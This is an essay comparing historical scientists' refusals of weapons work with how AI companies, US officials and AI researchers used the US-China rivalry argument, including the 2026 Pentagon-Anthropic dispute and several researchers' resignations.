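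Supporters thought the critics had misunderstood the aim. In the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986), Simon Worden of the SDI office argued that the shield didn't need to be perfect, only good enough to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, after which both countries could move to defences. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*, others said that most scientists couldn't judge a programme whose details were largely secret. One supporter, in a speech reported by the Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate*, accused many American scientists of helping a Soviet propaganda attack with misinformation. This accusation fits the prediction that advocates will treat refusal as disloyal.

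Many of the signers risked little by refusing, because they kept their jobs and could seek money elsewhere. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, argues that its organisers challenged military research at universities while working within existing institutions. For some physicists at government and industrial laboratories, signing the pledge would almost have meant promising to resign, so they circulated a milder letter asking Congress to limit the programme. More than 2,000 people signed the letter.

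Professors who objected could still lose funding or harm their careers. A senior Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, told the Senate he wasn't keen on funding outspoken critics, even for basic research. Andy Ruina, a Cornell professor who refused all Pentagon money, said his refusal risked severe consequences for his career. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), biologists voted against seeking navy money for training, then reversed the decision after learning it would affect their department's budget.

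The boycott also put pressure on people who wanted the money. James Melcher, an engineering professor at MIT, said colleagues avoided talking about Star Wars the way people avoid things that disgust them. Jack Ruina (not his Cornell namesake) shared the critics' worries about the programme's goals in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to refuse. So in some departments the work carried a professional stigma, despite a president's appeal to national security.

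Despite the stigma, universities still took SDI money. Their SDI funding rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then fell to $101.3 million in 1987, in 1982 dollars. The SDI office said that the boycott had "absolutely no impact", although its head, General James Abrahamson, had earlier complained that the signatures were having a lot of impact. Congress tried to cut the programme's budget, but a congressional aide who followed the subject couldn't say how much the boycott had contributed to that.

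### The cases compared

| Case | Was the rival effort real? | What participants knew | Who refused or objected | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | At first, but Germany gave up | Little for certain until late 1944 | Rotblat left; the Chicago group raised concerns about using the bomb | For Rotblat, a false spying charge, a ban on explaining himself and lost papers |
| American hydrogen bomb | Yes | The Soviets had an atomic bomb; their progress beyond that was uncertain | All eight advisers at the 1949 meeting | The advice later counted against Oppenheimer |
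| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Yes, though America's all-out effort began only in 1950 | America had atomic bombs and might build larger ones | Sakharov, over testing | Nothing serious until his removal in 1968 |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | They had suspicions but no evidence of active American sites | Alibek, after the 1991 inspection | Pressure to resume, then emigration |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Soviet missiles were real, and so was Soviet work on defences | Much of the debate was public | More than 7,000 American academics | A source of funding, and for some a risk to their careers |

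Secrecy and dependence on the employer fit the pattern of refusals better than whether the rival was real. Soviet biologists worked for years against an American programme that didn't exist. Thousands of American physicists refused to work on SDI, even though the missiles it was meant to stop were real. Rotblat couldn't discuss his reasons with colleagues, and Biopreparat gave its military scientists false identities. The physicists who pledged to refuse SDI work could argue with one another and apply for other grants.

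Oppenheimer's committee and the SDI critics mostly accepted that the Soviet Union was dangerous, which is evidence against the prediction that objectors will dispute the threat itself. They argued that the proposed weapon wouldn't make America safer, so they could oppose it without proving anything about Soviet intentions. Critics of racing to superintelligence make a similar argument when they say that nobody yet knows how to control it.

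### What carries over to AI

These cases show that a false belief about a rival can help sustain a forbidden programme for years, and that a profession doesn't always stay silent when the threat is real. They can't show how often either happens. They are well known partly because Rotblat left, Sakharov became a dissident and Alibek told his story abroad. Thousands of their colleagues stayed and published nothing about why. Other cases might give a different impression. In 1957, for example, 18 leading West German scientists publicly refused to work on an atomic bomb, and Science for the People credits them with killing the project.

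The biggest difference between these weapons programs and frontier AI is that private companies do most of the AI work. The Manhattan Project had one customer, the US government, and at first one rival, Germany, but it continued after Germany surrendered. AI companies have investors and paying customers who would want better models even if China stopped competing. Their researchers can also change employers, which Sakharov couldn't, and can read their critics every day.

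When it comes to refusing work, AI researchers are more like the laboratory staff of the 1980s than the professors. A professor could turn down one grant and stay, but an employee of a frontier company who won't help build the next model may have to change teams or resign. Academics could organise their own pledge, but the companies don't rely on university departments to train their models. A new Manhattan Project, which some have proposed, would make refusal even harder by adding secrecy.

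Commercial work also makes it harder to judge researchers' motives by whether they stay after a rival is gone. If China agreed to inspections tomorrow, an AI researcher would still have her salary, shares and interesting problems. If she stayed, that would be weak evidence about whether she had ever believed in the race, while leaving would be much stronger evidence.

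## How companies and officials have used the claim

Most of the physicists who turned down Star Wars money in the 1980s worked at universities. In 2018, Google employees showed that people inside a technology company could also refuse military work, at least when thousands of them refused together.

### Google's pledge against weapons

Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons but kept the option of other military work.

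Officials soon answered the protest by appealing to patriotism. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly helping the Chinese military. Google still kept its pledge for almost six more years.

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition in AI and that "democracies should lead". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, describes this as a notable pivot towards the government's security priorities.

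The argument that democracies should lead in AI doesn't support Google's decision to allow weapons work very well. Democracies could have kept leading with Google's help on everything except weapons. To justify the decision, Google also had to believe that democracies needed its weapons work in particular, although other American companies were eager to do that work.

Google's employees complained in 2025, but they organised nothing on the scale of 2018. Perhaps more of them had accepted the rivalry argument, but there are other possible explanations. In 2018 they wanted Google to cancel a particular contract, while in 2025 the company had changed the wording of a policy. Protest had also become riskier, because in 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. And Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work look more respectable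 to people who seldom thought about China. It is hard for outsiders to tell which of these causes mattered. The old objection hadn't disappeared, since in 2026 some Google employees went to court on behalf of a competitor that had refused the Pentagon.

### What the companies asked Washington for

OpenAI adopted the argument earlier and more openly. Sam Altman's July 2024 article about who would control AI presented only two futures, one democratic and one authoritarian. Like Anthropic's later scenarios for 2028, it left out loss of control and an agreement to slow down. It also gave a patriotic purpose to things OpenAI needed anyway, such as more data centres and power plants. That December, in a television interview alongside the head of the defence company Anduril, Altman repeated that America had to lead because its adversaries would use AI.

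Altman's position on regulation changed over the same period. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that he wanted sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

Early in 2025 the White House invited suggestions for a national AI plan, and Abiri studied the companies' responses. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said state laws on AI could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal rules to override state laws on frontier models, partly for national security. Anthropic supported strengthening America's dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly. It also warned that a shortage of electricity could push American developers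 abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

Abiri calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the race and can fix any problems afterwards. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. In his view, it presents a policy choice with several reasonable answers as a question of national survival, which makes leniency towards companies seem like the only patriotic answer.

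Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The example has nothing to do with frontier AI, and nobody thought the free world's survival depended on keeping Facebook intact. If a company will make this argument about almost any product, its use of the argument for AI is weak evidence of what the company believes.

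Another reason the submissions are weak evidence of what the companies believe is that companies seeking something from a government tend to address the topic it sets and use its vocabulary. President Trump had already ordered officials to write a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google's submission quoted those words with approval.

Abiri's reading doesn't fit every request. Anthropic also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which is hard to describe as deregulation. Even the requests to override state laws could be reasonable, because a company may find one strict federal law easier to follow than fifty different ones. But OpenAI proposed to replace the state laws with something voluntary.

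### Executives in uniform and a voluntary accord

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan presented regulation mainly as an obstacle. Under the plan, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money. Despite the race framing, the plan also backed safety research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

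A month earlier, the Army had made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer, and a former head of research at OpenAI. They could advise the Army part-time without giving up their careers. OpenAI also won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that month.

The commissions gave these men a recognised form of national service that the engineers under them didn't get. The commissions may still have changed how those engineers saw their employer. In 2018 Google's staff could say that a technology company had no business in war, which is harder to say at a company whose managers hold military rank.

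By September 2026, when Trump and Bessent were warning that everything depended on beating China, the administration also wanted to show that it took safety seriously. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main subjects as internal controls, audits and company board oversight. The companies also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining access they shouldn't have, and Trump promised a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December the White House said the six companies had agreed to have safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year.

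The accord is voluntary, as OpenAI had proposed in 2025. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. On the same occasion, Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, days after his summit with Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

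The rivalry argument hasn't stopped Washington from asking for safety measures, but it has probably affected what kind. Outside auditors can improve safety without slowing America much, while a law that let the government halt a training run could cause months of delay, and the accord contains nothing like that.

### Anthropic's two limits

Four days before Anthropic signed the accord, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a risk to national security. The label came out of a dispute over two contract clauses. Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

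American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

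That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum ordering officials to put the "any lawful use" condition in every AI contract and calling for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

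Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

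Amodei framed his refusal in terms of national defence. The *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) begins with his belief in using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that mass surveillance of Americans would undermine the democratic values that AI was supposed to protect. He said the law hadn't caught up with AI, which can now assemble a picture of anyone's life from movement and web browsing records that the government can buy without a warrant.

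He objected to autonomous weapons on more practical grounds. He thought they might one day be critical to America's defence, but that today's AI wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. This refusal was much narrower than that of the Google employees in 2018, who wanted nothing to do with war.

The Pentagon also had serious arguments for its position. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its AI work, told DefenseScoop that the department would follow existing surveillance laws and wanted guardrails suited to military use. But it would not let a supplier set those guardrails, because the department's business was "defending the country". Americans can vote out the president, who commands the armed forces, but they have no such control over the head of an AI company. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, an officer might have to check several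 contracts before acting.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael and Amodei had already quarrelled in December, when Michael raised a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on America and was outraged by Amodei's answer. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could hardly be expected to wait for a company's permission. But by Anthropic's account, the two limits had never interfered with the armed forces' use of Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

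### How officials described the refusal

The officials' public language was much harsher than their private emails. After Amodei published his statement, Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the military, as Fortune (2026) reported. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He called the company radical and left-wing, and said its selfishness was putting American lives at risk.

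About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic would have to keep providing its services for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

Anthropic offered to continue nearly all of its military work, but officials still described the two exceptions as a betrayal of the troops. This strongly supports the prediction that advocates of the rivalry argument will call refusal disloyal.

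Yet neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China in those posts. They complained that a company had tried to limit the commander-in-chief, an objection that didn't depend on competition with Chinese AI. The rivalry argument still strengthened their complaint somewhat, because a company can't easily call withholding part of its technology a small commercial matter after telling the country that the technology may decide the fate of democracy. Amodei had spent years explaining why the government needed AI like Claude, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act rested on the same claim.

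OpenAI struck its own deal with the department after the break with Anthropic, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". If he was right, the government got what it wanted from a more compliant supplier. But if the safeguards were meaningful, the government was willing to accept limits from a company it trusted, and its quarrel with Anthropic was partly about how the two sides treated each other.

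Some OpenAI and Google employees sided with Anthropic, a competitor, against the Department of War, a customer their employers wanted to keep. In their personal capacities, they filed a supporting brief that appears in the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about how people could misuse AI with catastrophic results.

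Hegseth thought Anthropic had disgraced itself by refusing, while the 38 researchers who signed the brief thought the refusal worth defending in public. They are a tiny part of the industry, and people who sign court papers are unlikely to be typical of it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in March after the Pentagon used two laws to exclude it. In August, Judge Lin ruled against the government under the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage national security systems. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. The officials' evidence of a risk was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the public announcements. In it, he said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

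Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see how officials use it. The government's conduct also undermined its claims. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. Lin doubted that anyone would write this to a suspected saboteur.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the government under the second law. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that openly enforcing the terms of a contract wasn't the kind of danger Congress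 had meant.

The ruling affects whether patriotic language can protect a company. Anthropic had argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and so couldn't cover an American company committed to national security. The majority replied that the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Pentagon could now use the law against contractors over ordinary licence terms. CCIA isn't neutral, but its worry seems fair, because a company can't defend itself by proving its loyalty if motives don't count.

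The government's supporters deny that the dispute was about loyalty. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology can't keep control over lawful military uses. That argument would justify choosing another supplier, which both sides agreed the Pentagon could do, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

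Neither court's ruling is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling blocks one of the two labels, and the other remains in effect. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

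### Protection or loyalty test

Anthropic is about the best available test of whether patriotic language protects a company that sets limits. It had argued for years that democracies must stay ahead, held a security clearance, and received only good reports from officials on Claude's performance. The government still treated it as an enemy within weeks of a public disagreement.

The government required every supplier to accept the same contract term, and the talk of patriotism came when one of them, Anthropic, refused. A company that had never mentioned China would have faced the same demand, so this was hardly a general test of loyalty to the cause of beating China. Anthropic's patriotism did not protect it, but there is little evidence that it caused the company's trouble with the government.

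Having a model the government wanted helped Anthropic most. The company announced Mythos in April, and by May the Pentagon was using it to find and repair weaknesses in government systems, even as the Pentagon phased out Anthropic's other tools (Business Today, 2026). Michael said that Anthropic would not be a supplier to the department, but he called Mythos a "national security moment", according to MeriTalk. The president had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, but by the end of September he and the company were signing an accord at the White House.

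An AI company can set limits on its work for the government, but the government may punish it for them, and another company may take the contract. This matters to researchers who hope that a patriotic employer will let them work on AI with a clear conscience. An engineer who joined Anthropic to defend democracy could find that officials in a democracy regard the company's limits as a betrayal. Some of its engineers may have felt prouder of their work as a result, while others may have begun to doubt the government they had helped to arm.

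### Who pays for the argument

Abiri's commercial explanation is easiest to test where the rivalry argument and a company's revenue point in different directions.

| What the company did | Effect on revenue | Does the rivalry argument require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google dropped its pledge against weapons work | Opened a market | Only if democracies need Google's weapons work |
| OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state AI laws | Probably lowered costs | Only if those laws would slow companies enough to matter |
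| Anthropic cut off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Gave up several hundred million dollars, by its own account | Yes |
| Anthropic kept two limits on military use | Put billions of dollars at risk | No |

The first two cases fit Abiri's explanation well. Both companies gained from what they did, and in each case the argument about China supports the company's actions only with an extra assumption that the company did little to defend.

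Anthropic's decision to cut off Chinese customers is the best evidence that its leaders believe what they say about China, but it does not prove it. A company that cared only about sales would have kept those customers. Amodei wrote that the decision went against Anthropic's "short-term interest", but its long-term interest may be different. Refusing to serve Chinese companies also makes distillation harder, which protects Anthropic from competitors. The revenue it gave up was also fairly small for a company that later feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in a single year.

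Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon was far more expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm about the label, and it feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue. It took that risk to defend limits on what a democratic government may do with AI. A company interested only in staying ahead of China would have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders hold some beliefs that cost them money, but in this case the belief was that democracies can misuse AI too.

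Nvidia and Anthropic have both invoked the goal of keeping America ahead in AI to support opposite policies on selling chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the sales help America stay ahead because they make Chinese developers depend on American technology. Anthropic argues that refusing to sell the chips is what keeps America ahead. One of the two must be largely wrong. So far, each has recommended the policy that suits its own business, since Nvidia makes chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would buy them.

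## What AI researchers say when they stay, protest or leave

Nvidia and Anthropic both profit from the policies they recommend, so it is hard to tell what they believe about China. Their employees have less need to say what US officials want to hear. In 2026 some AI researchers publicly explained why they or their colleagues build systems they fear. They talk about other AI companies at least as often as they talk about China.

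### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It opened with 1,134 signatures, and its website later listed 1,171, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

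The signers mention rivalry between nations once, writing that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They don't name the countries or suggest that one would use AI worse than another. Without that premise, competition may excuse taking part in the race, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to win it.

Seventy-six signers added personal comments. The dozen or so that the website shows first describe the race in similarly general terms. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls it deadly and says no single actor is willing to stop alone. His colleague Micah Carroll worries that "international competitive pressures" will leave little room for error. Christian Ryan of Anthropic comes closest to a patriotic appeal, writing that, as a foreign national, he sees an American-backed effort as essential for "the liberties of the free world" and for everyone's prosperity.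 But he cites those liberties as a reason to develop ways to slow AI development, while the rivalry argument uses them to justify building AI. These comments are too few to show how many signers worry about China.

The AI employees who signed the letter gave up little, since two of the largest employers supported it and signers did not have to promise to refuse any work. They were asking for conditions in which restraint would hurt their companies less. The physicists who signed the pledge against Star Wars in the 1980s, by contrast, gave up a source of funding.

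An earlier letter dealt with competition between companies. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Reece (2026) quotes their complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The signers thought this would work only if employees didn't know where their counterparts stood. They treated the rival company as a possible ally and hoped an open letter would be enough to establish some trust.

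### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He worked first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he didn't claim it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) makes clear in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

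Coxon gave different explanations for the two companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but kept going because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

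That is the same rivalry argument, with one company in place of the democracies and everybody else in place of China. It also makes building AI seem like a duty, because stepping back looks like handing a dangerous technology to someone worse. People can still make this argument when the news from China is reassuring, because they can name OpenAI, Google or Meta as the irresponsible rival instead.

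Coxon also mentioned foreign competition. The Associated Press, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), summarises him as saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. The Washington Times (2026) adds that he thought agreements between American companies had become more realistic since the attack on Hugging Face, but that the United States was not on track to prevent a global race. He was most direct in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), where he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help justify pushing ahead.

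Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried that it would. If he were trying to damage his former employer, he would probably have left out the first point. He had also quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned some OpenAI shares.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He later said he considered today's models low risk but worried about future systems that improve themselves (The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*). The only reason he gave for continuing his work was that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he did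 not name any American or Chinese rival.

His colleague Samuel Marks did give reasons. In a thread that Nolan describes, Marks wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. His mention of commercial pressure deserves some weight because it reflects poorly on his own industry. The "less responsible" competitors could be Chinese companies or other companies in San Francisco.

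*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that, if the risk is as high as Hubinger estimates, mutual restraint is better than winning alone when a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. The comparison is rough, because his figure covers AI from every source over ten years, but most people who take human extinction seriously would put it far above that threshold. So someone with Hubinger's beliefs has a strong reason to want an agreement with China, but can still reasonably doubt that his own company would reduce the danger by stopping alone.

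On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. But Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and Amodei ruled out a halt. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei had warned in an essay the day before that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. The chief executive thus named China in explaining how far Anthropic could slow down, which neither Hubinger nor Marks had done.

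None of these three accused Coxon of disloyalty, in sharp contrast to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic in February. Their responses count against the prediction that people who accept the rivalry argument will treat refusal as a betrayal, though colleagues who resented Coxon may have kept quiet. Still, a senior researcher was able to say publicly that a departing critic was right and go back to work, which suggests that neither fearing AI nor building it is discreditable inside Anthropic.

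### How former employees describe the reasoning

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic a few weeks before Coxon did. He had joined in October 2024, researched how to train AI to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a belief about rivals can influence a company's decisions.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. But anyone who believes that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good also has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. To them, a safety measure that might let a competitor overtake Anthropic looks harmful to the world as well as to the company. Zarkesh was gradually disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision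 that risked Anthropic falling behind.

Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Each change could have had a good reason, since a company far behind the frontier has little influence over the others. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with recent sacrifices. It let outside evaluators in, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

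His central point is that if Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by saying it can't trust others to lead, it has an incentive to keep distrusting them. Every sign that OpenAI takes safety seriously weakens Anthropic's case for moving fast. He thinks individuals have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may be doing harm. He admits he recognised his own motivated reasoning only after he left.

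Zarkesh calls Anthropic's views of both its competitors and China "dogmatic and hawkish" and thinks they have held back cooperation at home and abroad. He also accuses the company of speeding up China's AI development, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of its models, a practice called distillation. This should trouble believers in the rivalry argument most, because an engineer who improves Claude to stay ahead of China also gives Chinese companies a better model to copy. Anthropic wants to block distillation, and the engineer's reason for doing the work depends partly on whether that succeeds.

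The argument is more convincing about American rivals than about China. His best evidence that Anthropic should trust others more is that OpenAI published its perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that companies normally keep secret. He calls this an olive branch, though he notes that OpenAI may also favour a slowdown based on that measure because it would benefit. Beijing has made no comparable disclosure about its largest AI projects, and a company may be right to distrust others even when it has a motive to do so.

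In the three months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media. If like-minded colleagues had kept him from noticing some of his old biases, his new acquaintances may keep him from noticing new ones.

Jeff Wu gave a similar description in October, when New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *Why Are Top AI Researchers Defecting from Their Own Companies?* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, retells the interviews at length. Wu, who had spent six years at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, said that OpenAI stressed AI's benefits and so had to play down the worst risks. In his account, Anthropic stressed the risks and so needed a story about wicked competitors, in which OpenAI and China were irresponsible and Anthropic therefore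 had to push the race forward.

Wu, Coxon and Zarkesh all mention OpenAI and China together. Zarkesh wrote last and could have taken this from the other two, but all three had worked at Anthropic and could draw on their own experience. Their accounts suggest that people at the company make the argument about China among themselves, not only to senators and critics. It seems to be half of a broader argument, and the half about OpenAI would still apply if China accepted inspections.

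Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, described an argument that applies whoever the rival is. People repeatedly told him that the company would gather a great deal of power and then use it for good, for example by promoting sensible regulation. He calls this moral debt. The company needs more money, chips and capable models now, and it can put off the good deeds for as long as anyone else is still competing.

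The former employees had different reasons for leaving. Some objected to military contracts, while Pamela Mishkin, who had worked on economic research at OpenAI, was mainly concerned with making job losses less painful. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's major releases, wrote separately in The Atlantic about a culture of constant sprinting. He thought frontier companies should run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. According to Huxiu, he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one launch to the next that they had little time to consider deeper changes. People that busy may keep working for a long time without needing a justification.

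Coxon said that in his early years the work felt much like any other mathematical research, and he assumed he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos took the same view. A conversation about Anthropic's plans for the coming year finally made Coxon leave. Some people in that conversation no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation.

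Even so, he said his colleagues called themselves ants and would move to duller, lower-status jobs if the mission required it. This is some of the best evidence of sincerity in these accounts, because it comes from a critic and people who mainly wanted prestige would have refused to move. But they were serving Anthropic's mission, which is broader than staying ahead of China.

### Staying for one's country

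Amodei is the only one of these speakers who gives China as a reason of his own. When he refused the Pentagon's terms in February, he opened by saying that he believed in using AI to defend democracies. An employee who agreed with him could make a serious case for staying:

- Chinese companies are only months behind, and one person's resignation in San Francisco won't slow them down.
- The Chinese state can take over whatever those companies build, and it already uses AI for surveillance and repression.
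- Few people know how to train a frontier model, so an experienced researcher is harder to replace than most employees.
- America can delay for safety only if it has a lead to spend, so making models better now also pays for caution later.
- People who resign lose their influence over how the company uses what it has already built.

The fourth point is the most important because, if it holds, work on capabilities contributes to safety. But it depends on the company's willingness to give up its lead when the time comes. In his letter, Zarkesh writes that he saw great reluctance to risk falling behind, but also that Anthropic delayed a large training run. A researcher inside the company can see how it makes such decisions, and could reasonably use them to decide whether to stay.

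The third point is less convincing than it sounds, because Coxon's departure doesn't appear to have delayed anything. People who accept the last point can end up staying in a job indefinitely. Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening carefully, agreeing, and then doing nothing.

Liu Shengyu, a Chinese researcher who writes kernels for DeepSeek, has published his reasons for staying. Kernels are the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips. In September he predicted that AI would match his best work within six months or a year. Zhang (2026) quotes him in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* as saying that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He concluded that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

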